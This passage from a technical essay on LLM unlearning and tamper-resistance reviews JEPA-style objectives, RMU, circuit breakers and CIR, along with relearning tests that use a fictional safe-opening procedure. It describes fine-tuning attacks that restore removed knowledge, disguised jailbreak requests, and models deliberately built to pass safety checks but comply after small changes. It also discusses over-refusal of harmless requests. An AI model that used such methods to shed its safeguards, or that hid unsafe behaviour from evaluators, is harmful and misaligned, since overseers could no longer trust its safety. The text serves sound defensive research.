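| Align-then-Unlearn, 20% | 13.5 | 15.3 | 25.9 | 52.3 | 41.5 | 64.5 |

Align-then-Unlearn removes the targeted knowledge and leaves general knowledge intact, but it has no clear advantage over gradient ascent, which is far simpler. At the last checkpoint, the two methods had removed about the same amount of knowledge, and Align-then-Unlearn had done more damage to related knowledge on the fill-in-the-blank questions. The lack of a retain-set term in its unlearning loss may explain some of this damage. The scores on adversarial prompts were almost equal (25.9 against 26.3), although a method based on meaning should do better there.

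The method also needs adjusting for each concept. A threshold that worked for one person worked less well for others. Spohn and colleagues tried applying the loss at layers 10, 20 and 30 of the model's 32, and no layer was consistently best. For Warren Buffett, though, unlearning at layer 10 left accuracy on the forget questions at 54%, while unlearning at layer 20 left it at 12%.

None of these experiments includes a relearning attack. Spohn and colleagues cite earlier work in which retraining, even on unrelated data, brought back knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. They hypothesise that a method acting on the middle layers may better withstand some attacks on hidden states. Retraining the head between rounds is a weak substitute for a relearning attack because it doesn't change the language model's weights, as an attacker would.

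The results also provide little evidence about LLM-JEPA, because MPNet supplies the targets and the language model learns only to make one kind of prediction less likely, not to make accurate predictions.

### Three choices of views and target

To use a JEPA objective on the Marlow 7 problem, a developer would first have to choose the two views. The most obvious pair is a harmful request, such as "How do I open a Marlow 7 without the code?", and a refusal, such as "I can't help with getting into someone else's safe." Training then moves the prediction made from the request towards the hidden state of the refusal. Huang and colleagues showed that LLM-JEPA can at least train on similar pairs, factual questions and their answers, although the answers were only a few tokens long.

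A refusal expresses unwillingness, so a developer who wants to remove knowledge might prefer a target that expresses ignorance, such as "I don't know how that safe works." *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar without a predictor. It redirects the hidden states of the forget set to regions in which the model expresses an inability to answer. This kind of target doesn't guarantee removal either, because a model can learn to claim ignorance while keeping the knowledge.

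Another option is to pair a disguised request with its plain form. The disguised request might be "Write a scene in which a retired burglar teaches her nephew to open a Marlow 7, step by step", and the target would be the hidden state of the plain question. If the model already refuses the plain question, it should learn to refuse the disguised one too. In the closest harmless experiment, LLM-JEPA learned to predict one paraphrase from another.

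This design could help against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying, but it looks weak against fine-tuning. In the two-number example, the first number measures how much of the procedure is present, and the model refuses when the second is above 2. After safety training, the plain question produces (5, 4), so the model refuses. The disguised request might produce (3, 1), so the model writes the scene. Training the two to match moves the disguised request to (5, 4). The model now refuses it, but more of the procedure is present than before. An attacker who then fine-tunes the model on plain questions with compliant answers would probably lower the second number for disguised requests too, because training has tied them together.

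The remaining design follows Align-then-Unlearn, with predictor tokens in place of the head. The first view is a passage from the manual that stops just before the procedure, and training pushes the predicted continuation away from the concept. This design targets knowledge and needs no written refusals. The developer has to decide where in the passage to apply the loss, because some sentences, such as one about the safe's fireproof lining, don't lead to anything harmful. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) unlearns without a predictor. It lets the developer mark positions in each text, such as the tokens of an answer, and acts on the last-layer hidden states from which the model predicts those tokens.

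*Forget What Comes Next* aims for statistical independence, meaning that the hidden state gives no information about the token that follows. Requiring only that the new hidden state be far from the old one is weaker. If training moves the hidden state from (5, 0) to (−5, 0), its cosine with the old one falls from 1 to −1, the lowest possible value. But the new hidden state contains exactly as much information about the procedure, and an attacker only has to train the later layers to reverse the sign.

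Tests of other unlearning methods also suggest that a developer who attacked the continuation design only with harmless text could easily mistake suppression for removal. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) took models that had unlearned facts about invented authors and fine-tuned them on the forget set, the retain set or both. A model could seem robust to fine-tuning on the retain set and still return most of the forgotten content when the forget set was added. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) compared five ways of suppressing a broad harmful tendency. After further training on unrelated data, all five models gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, including the one that had received only ordinary fine-tuning.

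### A combined loss

The request-to-refusal design shows most directly what a predictive term could add to safety training. A possible loss is

L = L_next-token + λ × D(p, t) + μ × ‖h − h₀‖².

The next-token loss applies to every example and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The predictive term applies only to harmful requests. It measures the distance between the prediction p and the target t, which is the hidden state of the refusal. The last term applies only to harmless requests, where it measures how far the hidden state h has moved from the original model's hidden state h₀ for the same request. The weights λ and μ set the balance between the three terms.

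Suppose λ is 1, μ is 0.1 and D is the cosine distance. There is no predictor token yet, so p is the hidden state at the end of the request, in the middle layer that holds the two numbers. A frozen copy of the original model reads only the refusal and produces the target, (0, 4). Because the copy's input doesn't include the request, the target contains nothing of the procedure.

The harmful example is the plain question about opening the safe without its code. Before training, it produces the vector (5, 0), and the model gives each token of the refusal a probability of 0.05, so the next-token loss is 3.00. The vectors (5, 0) and (0, 4) are at right angles, so the predictive term is 1 and the total loss is 4.00.

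Ordinary safety training would raise the second number to 4 and the probability of each refusal token to, say, 0.9. The next-token loss would then be only 0.105, which leaves little to gain from further training on refusals. But the cosine between (5, 4) and (0, 4) is 0.625, so the predictive term still adds 0.375, for a total of 0.48. To remove that 0.375, training has to reduce the 5. If the hidden state reaches (0, 4), the total falls to 0.105. The best argument for the objective as a defence is that it can keep changing the harmful part of a hidden state after the model has learned to refuse.

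With cosine distance, however, the model can lower the loss more easily by increasing the second number. If that number grows to 40, the cosine between (5, 40) and (0, 4) is 0.992, and the predictive term almost vanishes although the 5 remains. An attacker would then only have to shrink the 40. Squared error doesn't have this weakness, because it is 25 for (5, 4), 1,321 for (5, 40) and 0 only for (0, 4). It therefore seems the better choice for a defence, with a smaller λ to offset its larger values.

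The harmless question "How do I change the battery in my Marlow 7?" produces (1, 0) in the original model, because it has a little to do with the manual. If the model gives each token of the correct answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Training on the harmful question may raise the second number for anything that mentions the safe, and so move the harmless question to (1, 3). The model then refuses to explain how to change a battery. If the probability of each correct token drops to 0.05, the next-token loss rises to 3.00, and the preservation term adds 0.1 × 3² = 0.9. Training to reduce the total loss of 3.90 pushes the hidden state back towards (1, 0).

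This correction depends on having such questions in the training data. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to refuse even after someone disables their known refusal mechanisms, also has to balance refusing harmful requests with answering safe ones. Its training data includes refusals of harmful requests, along with helpful answers to ordinary instructions and to prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. The original model writes all of these responses, so training is less likely to change its style.

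A preservation term can also protect some of what the developer wants to remove. A locksmith's question about how the dial of a Marlow 7 works might produce the hidden state (3, 0), because a good answer uses part of the procedure. Keeping that state unchanged preserves the 3, which an attacker could use to rebuild the rest of the procedure.

### How predictor tokens could absorb the change

With one predictor token after the request, p becomes that token's hidden state, which gives training another way to lower the loss. The hidden state at the end of the request can stay at (5, 4), as after ordinary safety training, while the predictor token attends to it and produces (0, 4). The prediction is then perfect, so the total loss equals the next-token loss, which is still 0.105 because the model refuses. A model that no longer has the procedure has the same loss, so training does not favour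 removing the procedure.

The model needs to learn very little for this to happen. A predictor token has its own input vector, so the weights can process it differently from ordinary words. At that position, the model only has to copy the second number and drop the first. Each token attends only to those before it, so the predictor token cannot affect the request's hidden states while the model runs, and the request produces (5, 4) whether or not a predictor token follows.

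LLM-JEPA uses its predictor tokens only during training. In ordinary use, the model would begin its answer from (5, 4) and never produce the clean (0, 4). A provider could append the token to every request and have the model answer from there, but anyone with the weights could leave it out. The attacker would then be fine-tuning much the same suppressed model as one trained without the predictive term.

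Training might not go entirely this way, because the predictive loss also sends gradients through the predictor token into the request's hidden states, which would probably change to some extent. There is indirect evidence for this from tests on search patterns, where LLM-JEPA brought the two views' hidden states closer together with or without a predictor token, but less so when the token could do part of the prediction. It is unknown how much of a harmful procedure would survive.

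Making the predictor simpler wouldn't solve the problem. A quarter-turn loses no information, and it takes (5, 0) to (0, 5), which points in the same direction as the refusal. Zhang and colleagues make the same point more generally with their coordinate-change argument.

Training the predictor first and then freezing it, as Align-then-Unlearn does with its head, would help more. The language model would then have to change its own hidden states to alter the prediction. LLM-JEPA can't do this as it stands, because its predictor and encoder share all their weights, so freezing one would freeze the other. The developer would need a separate head, and would have to keep retraining it so that the model couldn't simply learn hidden states that make the head's predictions wrong.

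The simplest solution is to use no predictor tokens. The hidden state at the end of the request must then match the target itself, as in the example that moved from (5, 4) to (0, 4). But without a predictor, nothing distinguishes the JEPA objective from a representation-matching defence, which moves hidden states towards or away from chosen targets. The predictor may hinder the removal of harmful knowledge more than it helps.

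Even direct matching covers only the positions and layers where the developer applies it. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the directions in hidden states that correspond to harmfulness and to refusal. It found that a model can recognise harmful content while writing it, even if it failed to recognise the request as harmful. Its method therefore links the two directions in the response as well as in the prompt. This finding concerns recognition, so it is only an analogy for relearning, but a similar gap could matter here. If a defence changes only the hidden state at the end of the request, the model may still assemble a harmful procedure as it writes the answer. An attacker who fine-tunes on questions and answers trains the model at those later positions.

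A developer could test the predictor's effect by training two models on the same data, one with a predictor token and one without, and attacking both without the token. If the harmful behaviour returned faster in the model trained with the token, some of the change from training probably depended on the token being present.

### Over-refusal and the choice of target

Over-refusal is the tendency to refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to cues that harmful and harmless requests share. For example, "How do I open a Marlow 7 without the code?" contains the innocent phrases "how do I open" and "Marlow 7", which safety training can tie to refusal along with the harmful part. The paper proposes a method that takes such phrases into account when fine-tuning the model for safety.

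A predictive term could make this worse, because it moves the whole hidden state of the request towards the refusal. The harmless request "How do I open my Marlow 7 with the code?" differs from the harmful one by only two words. Direct matching has to move the harmful request to (0, 4) and leave the harmless one almost where it was. The developer would need many such pairs, or the model might learn to refuse whenever a request mentions the safe.

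The target is also uncertain, because there are many good ways to refuse. The model can decline in one sentence, suggest a locksmith or explain that it needs proof of ownership. Squared error is minimised by predicting the average of these refusals' hidden states. As Dinh and Vo note, the objective therefore works best when that average is a representative target. If two refusals sit at (1, 4) and (−1, 4), their average is (0, 4), which is still a refusal. But the training data might also include replies that change the subject, which sit at (−3, 0). The average of (1, 4) and (−3, 0) is (−1, 2), which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the model wouldn't refuse.

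A single fixed sentence would make the target easy to predict, but it might also make the refusal easy to remove. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and linked repetitive openings, such as always beginning with the same apology, to refusals that depend on only a few hidden-state directions, which an attacker can delete. More varied openings spread the refusal over more directions and made it harder to delete. The experiments tested only deletion, so they don't show whether variety also slows fine-tuning.

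The developer could instead aim for a region that includes many refusals. *Less is More* takes this approach to unlearning, without a predictor. It derives a small set of directions from a few safe reference prompts and aligns the model's hidden states with them. In the two-number example, the region could be every vector whose first number is zero. A predictive term would then penalise (5, 4) only for the 5, and the next-token loss would teach the model how to phrase the refusal. The choice of reference prompts would matter a great deal, because if the sample refusals discussed how the safe works, the region could include the direction of the procedure, and the penalty on the 5 would disappear.

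## How relearning tests work

A developer who applied one of these designs to the Marlow 7 procedure would still have to check whether the procedure remained in the weights. The usual method is a relearning test, which measures how much of the lost behaviour a relearning attack restores. What the result shows depends mainly on the training data.

### What the tester trains on

In the most direct test, the tester trains the model on the forgotten material, in this case the leaked manual. Any model will learn the procedure with enough training on the manual, so the tester measures how many steps this takes. Suppose the defended model can recite the procedure after 40 steps. If a similar model that has never seen the manual needs 2,000 steps, the defended model must have kept most of what it needed, but if the similar model needs only 50, the defence removed nearly everything.

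A comparison model of this kind is expensive because someone has to train it from scratch on data filtered to exclude the manual. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies this kind of filtering. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) regard the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with measuring relearning time. They also note that the measure works badly for defences designed to slow fine-tuning. Such a defence can make hidden knowledge look erased.

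At the other extreme, the tester trains only on harmless text. If the procedure returns after training on school mathematics, it must still have been in the weights, because the new data couldn't have taught it. An informal study posted on an online forum tried this on six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, one version's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology rose from 28% to 70%, close to the original model's 73%. Another version's accuracy rose from 26% to 54%, but its score on a general exam also rose, from 25% to 55%. Unlearning had damaged that version so badly that almost any sensible training might have improved it, which makes its gain poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

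If nothing returns after harmless training, the tester learns little, since the training gave the model no particular reason to bring the procedure up.

Training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on the rest avoids most of these problems.

| Training data | Test questions | If the knowledge returns | If it doesn't return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forgotten material | The same material | The weights may have kept it, or the model may have learned it afresh | Either removal or a defence that slows all training |
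| Some of the forgotten facts | The other forgotten facts | The weights still held those facts | Either removal or hiding that this training couldn't undo |
| Harmless text | The forgotten material | The weights still held it, unless the model improved in general | Weak evidence of removal |

### Why held-out facts separate recovery from teaching

Suppose the manual also lists a hundred details about the safe, such as the thickness of the door, the supplier of the dial and the year of the first model, and none of them can be worked out from the others. A tester can train the unlearned model on eighty of the details and question it on the other twenty. If it gets far more of those right than it would by guessing, the answers must already have been in its weights before this training.

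Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The answer is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the year in which the World Health Organization began, 1948. Had the true answer been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the random variation between any two training runs. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so they use accuracy on held-out facts as an estimate.

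Deeb and Roger built four sets of multiple-choice questions, about the years of twentieth-century events, ordinary exam subjects, hazardous biology and computer security, and the birthdays of invented people. The hazardous questions came from a benchmark called WMDP. Many of its questions overlap, so they kept only 785 of 3,260 questions. In each test they retrained the model on 628 questions and scored it on 157 others. The unlearning used plain sentences instead of questions, so that a method couldn't succeed merely by making the model forget one format.

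The experiments covered three unlearning methods, mostly on Llama 3 8B. One combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Another trains the model on wrong answers. The third, RMU, is a representation-matching defence that disturbs the model's hidden states on harmful text. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5%. For knowledge from the model's original training, retraining on the accessible facts restored accuracy on the held-out facts to at least 88% of its level before unlearning.

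Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, on the questions about years until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, the same as guessing among four choices. Held-out accuracy was still high after retraining.

The birthdays provided a check on the method. They are random, so one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. After the same retraining, a model that had not seen any of them before reached at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, so the retraining taught it very little about those.

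The birthdays also gave a different result from the other datasets. Deeb and Roger had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. Retraining then recovered most of the birthdays after RMU, but accuracy stayed below 35% of the original model's after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests with invented facts, such as the invented authors in *Distance Is Not Enough*, can make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from the original training.

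An earlier version of the birthday dataset accidentally listed some names twice with different dates. With that version, retraining did recover the unlearned birthdays, so this small flaw was enough to reverse the conclusion.

To check that retraining can expose knowledge a model is known to have, Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they deliberately hid birthdays. They trained only the first half of its layers on the dates until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to withhold some birthdays and give others. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. That is about the same as the model's accuracy on the birthdays it was supposed to keep (82%), so there was little left to recover.

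If training on the door's thickness restores the dial supplier's name, some trace of the name must have survived in the weights, and an attacker can use that trace too. One might object that the test is too severe, because unlearning could remove the facts but leave a recognisable gap that a little related data fills in again. This seems implausible for independent facts, since neither the gap nor the door's thickness supplies the missing name.

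The more serious worry is that a method could pass the test without removing the facts. If it hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. The test also suits facts better than skills such as the Marlow procedure, whose steps depend on one another. Someone who knows three of the steps may be able to guess the fourth.

### The recovered share

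The recovered share is the part of the lost accuracy that retraining wins back:

recovered share = (accuracy after relearning − accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning)

Suppose a model correctly answers 65% of the held-out questions before unlearning, 27% after it and 55% after relearning. Unlearning lowered its accuracy by 38 percentage points and relearning restored 28 of them, so the recovered share is 28/38, or about 74%.

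Deeb and Roger calculate their 88% differently, by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model in the example stayed at 65%, their measure would give 55/65, or about 85%. It would give 42% even if relearning had recovered nothing, because the model would still get 27% right, mostly by guessing. In the example, 88% on their measure would correspond to an accuracy of 57% and a recovered share of about 79%. Their conclusion still holds after the conversion, but a comparison of defences shouldn't mix the two measures.

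Retraining can improve a model's score simply by getting it used to the format of the questions. Their measure has the advantage of accounting for this, because the original model gets the same training. A tester who reports the recovered share should retrain the original model too.

Small test sets make both measures imprecise. Deeb and Roger ran each test with two sets of 157 held-out questions and calculated a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. In the example, if only the 55% were off by that much, the recovered share could be anywhere from 59% to 88%, so two defences with recovered shares of 74% and 65% could easily be equally good.

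### Layered Unlearning and raw text

Retraining a model on some of the facts it has unlearned can also bring back unrelated ones. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that this happens because ordinary unlearning creates a single inhibitor that suppresses everything in the forget set. Retraining on any part of the set would disable the inhibitor and bring back the rest.

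The method is meant to create several inhibitors by unlearning in stages. Suppose the developer divides the details in the Marlow manual into groups A, B and C. The first stage unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C. The second unlearns A and B while keeping C, and the third unlearns all three groups. If each stage adds an inhibitor, retraining on B disables the two that cover B but leaves the one that covers only A. Retraining on A disables all three inhibitors, because every stage suppressed A.

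Qian and colleagues first tried this on a simple classifier that sorts points on a plane. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A to only 30%, but relearning A still brought accuracy on B back to 96%, so the protection worked in only one direction. In a tiny language model with a vocabulary of three tokens, it worked in both directions. Relearning one group raised accuracy on the other by an average of 17 points, compared with 43 after ordinary unlearning.

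They then applied the method to Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with WMDP questions divided into three groups. They combined it with RMU and with SimNPO, a method related to gradient ascent. They retrained each model in two ways, on multiple-choice questions and on ordinary text about the same material. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a group left out of the retraining.

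| Method | Retrained on C, tested on A: questions | Retrained on C, tested on A: raw text | Retrained on A, tested on C: questions | Retrained on A, tested on C: raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43 | 50 | 45 | 49 |
| Layered RMU | 26 | 36 | 50 | 54 |
| SimNPO | 52 | 55 | 50 | 54 |
| Layered SimNPO | 42 | 47 | 41 | 40 |

Retraining the layered RMU model on questions from C leaves its accuracy on A close to the 25% that guessing would give. An attacker who has the questions from A does slightly better against the layered model than against the ordinary one. A developer using the method would presumably want the last group to contain the material that attackers are most likely to have.

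For RMU, training on raw text raised accuracy by an average of 5 points more than training on multiple-choice questions did. For layered RMU, the difference was 10 points when the attacker used a later group to recover an earlier one, and 6 points in the other direction. Qian and colleagues suggest that raw text may realign a model's hidden states more directly. For SimNPO and its layered version, the choice of format made no difference on average.

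RMU acts on hidden states, as a JEPA objective does, so a tester who used only multiple-choice questions might overestimate a JEPA defence. Another possible explanation is that a passage of text contains more information than a short question, so it is harder to be sure that none of it helps with the held-out answers.

Layered unlearning is also laborious to test thoroughly. With three groups, an attacker could hold any of six incomplete combinations of them, and with ten groups there would be 1,022. Qian and colleagues didn't test whether harmless fine-tuning undoes the protection.

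### The limits of multiple-choice scores

In a multiple-choice test, the testing program usually compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four options and counts the most probable one as its choice, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. A model that writes nonsense in reply to every question can still get a good score, as some models in the forum study did.

In that study, deleting a direction associated with the forgotten material from the hidden states of two unlearned models raised their scores on hazardous biology without any fine-tuning. Only 40% of the recovered answers examined in one model, and 47% in the other, came with reasoning that supported them. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the chosen option, made no sense or was irrelevant to it.

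The recovery procedure caused only part of this. On questions that the same models had answered correctly throughout, their reasoning supported the answer only 60 to 63% of the time, so unlearning had probably already damaged their ability to explain their answers. The samples were small. The comparable check after fine-tuning was even smaller, and its evaluator knew which model had produced each answer. These percentages are too rough to use for correcting other studies' scores, but they are a good reason to read some of the answers.

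### Models that look safe until someone retrains them

Inspecting a model's answers and hidden states takes fewer resources than a relearning test, but Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* that it can give a false result. They trained an altered version of each of three safety-trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The altered versions refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply after a small change to their hidden states in one middle layer.

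On direct harmful requests, the altered models were at least as safe as the originals. A classifier that uses hidden states to separate refusals from compliant answers gave both versions nearly identical scores. But under harmful fine-tuning, the altered models complied with at least 80% of the test requests by the fifth training step, the earliest point at which Jiang and colleagues checked. The originals took 10, 17 and 25 steps to do so, on average over three runs. The altered models also became unsafe first when the harmful training data came from a source not used to build them.

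The classifier failed because it used the hidden states of the response, while the weakness appeared in the hidden state at the end of the request. In the middle layers, that hidden state resembled a harmful model's, and it moved back towards the safe model's only near the output. LLM-JEPA computes its loss at the last layer, so it could miss a similar weakness.

Jiang and colleagues built these models deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training produces them. They found no large weakness of this kind in four released models with safety training. But developers who use a predictive objective also reshape hidden states deliberately, so they can't assume that a model with tidy hidden states will resist retraining.

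### How small changes to a test alter its result

A relearning test can mislead if the attack is too weak. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated published tests of two defences on the models their developers released. For one of the two, representation noising, they kept the original code and settings but shuffled the training data, and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The original test used a fixed data order, and its result was within the range of the five runs.

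Results also changed when Qi and colleagues used a different implementation of the same training procedure, adjusted its settings slightly or altered the prompt template, the standard text around each question. They want claims about AI safeguards to be as specific as the ratings given to physical safes. One common rating means only that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes.

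Later work searches for strong attacks more systematically. *TamperBench* tries 40 configurations for each combination of model and attack and keeps the most harmful result, provided the model's score on a general exam has fallen by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search can select a model that is now of little use. In one case, fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%.

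Whether a defence seems to work can depend on the strength of the attack. *TamperBench* includes Booster, a defence that simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training. With carefully chosen settings, Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after a deliberately weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. After a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of Booster tested.

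A single score at the end of an attack also doesn't show how long the defence lasted. A model that holds out for 400 training steps is harder to attack than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) therefore measures a model every 100 steps. Each time, it multiplies the model's safety, which is its error rate on questions about hazardous biology, by its average accuracy on general tests, then adds up the results over the whole attack. A model with an error rate of 0.7 and a general accuracy of 0.6 scores 0.42. With the same error rate but a general accuracy of 0.2, it scores 0.14, so a defence can't score well by ruining the model's general abilities.

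A model that never knew much hazardous biology gets a high safety score whether or not it has any defence, which is a drawback when judging removal. The two highest scores went to undefended models, Phi-3-mini and a small version of Qwen3. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-mini's training data may explain its robustness. The recovered share avoids the problem of differing initial knowledge by comparing each model with its own earlier performance.

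### A fair test of a JEPA defence

A tester could run the experiment without dangerous material by using the questions about historical years, which models can already answer from their original training. One view would be a question, such as when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, and the other would be a reply that expresses ignorance. The loss would combine the predictive term with next-token training on the same pairs.

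The most important comparison is with a model trained on the same data but with the predictive weight λ set to zero. Fine-tuning on replies such as "I don't know" will suppress the answers by itself, so only the difference between the two models can be evidence for the predictive objective. Because the predictive term roughly doubles the computation, the tester should also train a λ = 0 model for longer to see whether extra training works equally well.

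Another version of the model should be trained on random targets. For each question, the tester picks a random vector of the same length as the real target and keeps it fixed throughout training. If this model resists relearning equally well, the benefit comes from disturbing the hidden states rather than from what they predict. Swapping the real targets between questions wouldn't be a good substitute, because they all represent similar expressions of ignorance.

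The tester should also vary the number of predictor tokens, for example using none (direct matching), one, two and four. They should attack every model that has predictor tokens both with and without them, in case the tokens absorbed most of the change.

Each attack needs to be run with several learning rates and random seeds, and every model should get the same amount of searching. Suppose there are six versions of the model (λ = 0, random targets with one predictor token, and the four numbers of tokens), each trained with three seeds, for a total of 18 models. Three kinds of attack data, four learning rates and three seeds give 36 attacks on each model, or 648 in total. Repeating the attacks with predictor tokens on the 12 models that have them adds another 432. Doing all 1,080 runs is realistic only for small models, at least at first.

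The tester should fix the attack budget in both steps and tokens. Five hundred steps with 8 texts of 200 tokens each use 800,000 tokens, but with 64 texts per step they use 6.4 million. A limit on steps alone would also favour raw text over short questions, which contain fewer tokens. The budget has to be large enough to be realistic, and *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost only about $200. It also says there are no rigorous studies of how the number of steps needed changes with model size, so a result from small models might not carry over to large ones.

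Every model should also learn a harmless task, such as turning descriptions into search patterns. If a defence doubles the time needed both to relearn the historical years and to learn search patterns, it has probably just made the model harder to train.

Suppose the model with λ = 0 has a recovered share of 74%, direct matching reduces it to 50%, and adding a predictor token raises it to 70%. The predictor would have absorbed most of the change, and the developer would do better without it. To justify the predictor, a version with predictor tokens would need a clearly lower recovered share than both direct matching and random targets, even when the attacker leaves the tokens out and trains on raw text.

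## Defences that reshape hidden states without a predictor

Several published defences move harmful hidden states without a predictor, and researchers have tried to undo most of these defences with fine-tuning. The results apply to a JEPA objective only by analogy, but they are the closest available evidence on which changes to hidden states persist after fine-tuning.

### Pushing harmful hidden states away

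The three oldest methods date from 2024 and move the hidden states of harmful text away from their original positions. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, came out together with the WMDP questions. The developer picks a random vector u, keeps it fixed, and trains the model to bring the hidden state h of every token in the forget set close to a multiple of it:

L_RMU = Σ ‖h − c·u‖²

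The sum runs over the tokens, and c sets the length of the target. Another term keeps the hidden states of harmless text near their original values. If c·u is (3, −4), the Marlow question's hidden state of (5, 0) has a loss of 2² + 4² = 20. Once training has moved the hidden states of every harmful passage to (3, −4), the passages are indistinguishable at that layer. The method causes this collapse deliberately and confines it to the forget set.

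RMU applies its loss at a single layer. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) chose among layers 6, 11 and 16 when tuning RMU for comparison with their own method. The layers below the chosen one can keep computing much of what they did before. An attacker may therefore only have to undo the change to the hidden states at the chosen layer, which would explain why RMU is easy to reverse.

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced, have no fixed destination. For harmful text, the loss is

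L_CB = max(0, cos(h, h₀)),

where h₀ is the original model's hidden state. The loss starts at 1 and reaches zero when the two are at right angles, for example when (5, 0) has become (0, 5). The method applies it to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. On harmless text, a second term penalises the distance between h and h₀. As in the earlier refusal example, the model can satisfy the cosine without losing the 5, since (5, 40) and (5, 0) have a cosine of only 0.12.

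Representation noising pushes hidden states towards noise at many layers at once and also uses gradient ascent on harmful answers. This is meant to leave no layer with intact information that fine-tuning could use to restore the rest.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, recount that RMU at first withstood both attempts to read the removed knowledge from hidden states and GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request. Other researchers then defeated RMU with small changes to GCG, and with fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

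In tests with held-out facts, Deeb and Roger had already recovered most of what RMU suppressed, and Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result on Llama 3.1 8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. RMU lowered accuracy on the computer-security questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining on other questions raised it to 54.6%, recovering about 90% of the lost accuracy. However, the original model didn't get the same retraining for comparison.

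RMU also lowered the model's score on a general exam from 65.1% to 52.8%. When Sondej and colleagues allowed far less damage, RMU removed almost nothing. The average probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each token of a correct biology answer fell only from 0.160 to 0.159 after unlearning. Much of RMU's apparent forgetting therefore seems to come with general damage.

The main evidence on circuit breakers comes from Sondej and Yang's *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025). They ran the method until the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 3%. Accuracy on the computer-security questions fell and then abruptly rose again during the run, because the term that preserves harmless text had undone the unlearning. The knowledge returned even when the attack started from the point of lowest accuracy. Representation noising did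 no better in the repeated attacks by Qi and colleagues.

### Sparing what harmless text shares

Sondej and Yang trace these failures to hidden states that harmful and harmless text share. A model can become less likely to name Paris as the capital of France by forgetting something about France, about capitals or about how sentences with "is" continue. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the weight change that unlearns this fact had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the change that unlearns the capital of Spain. For facts of a different kind, such as which element diamond contains, the similarity was 0.1 or less. An attacker who trains the model on other capitals would repair most of the damage and so restore the fact about Paris.

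Suppose a sentence from the Marlow manual reaches some layer as (20, 1), where the first number measures talk of locks in general and the second measures the procedure for opening this safe. Training changes each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, so the weights that multiply the first number change twenty times as much as those that multiply the second. The unlearning therefore mostly damages what the model knows about locks in general, and training on any locksmithing textbook can repair that damage.

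Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) sets the irrelevant parts of a layer's input to zero before it calculates the change in weights. It has no labels for what each direction means, so it treats directions that are common across many texts as irrelevant. To find them, it calculates the layer's average input and the principal components, which are the directions along which the inputs vary most. CIR removes 24 such directions from the inputs and 36 from the layer's gradients. What remains is mostly specific to the fact being unlearned.

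The method acts on the MLPs, the parts of each layer that hold most of a model's factual knowledge. Its loss, called MLP breaking, is

L = max(0, m · m₀) / (average of ‖m₀‖²),

where m is the MLP's output and m₀ is its output in the original model. The dot product replaces the cosine of circuit breakers. For (5, 40) and (5, 0) it is 25, exactly what it was before the 40 appeared, so the model has to reduce the 5. Layers 6 to 12 of Llama's 32 worked best.

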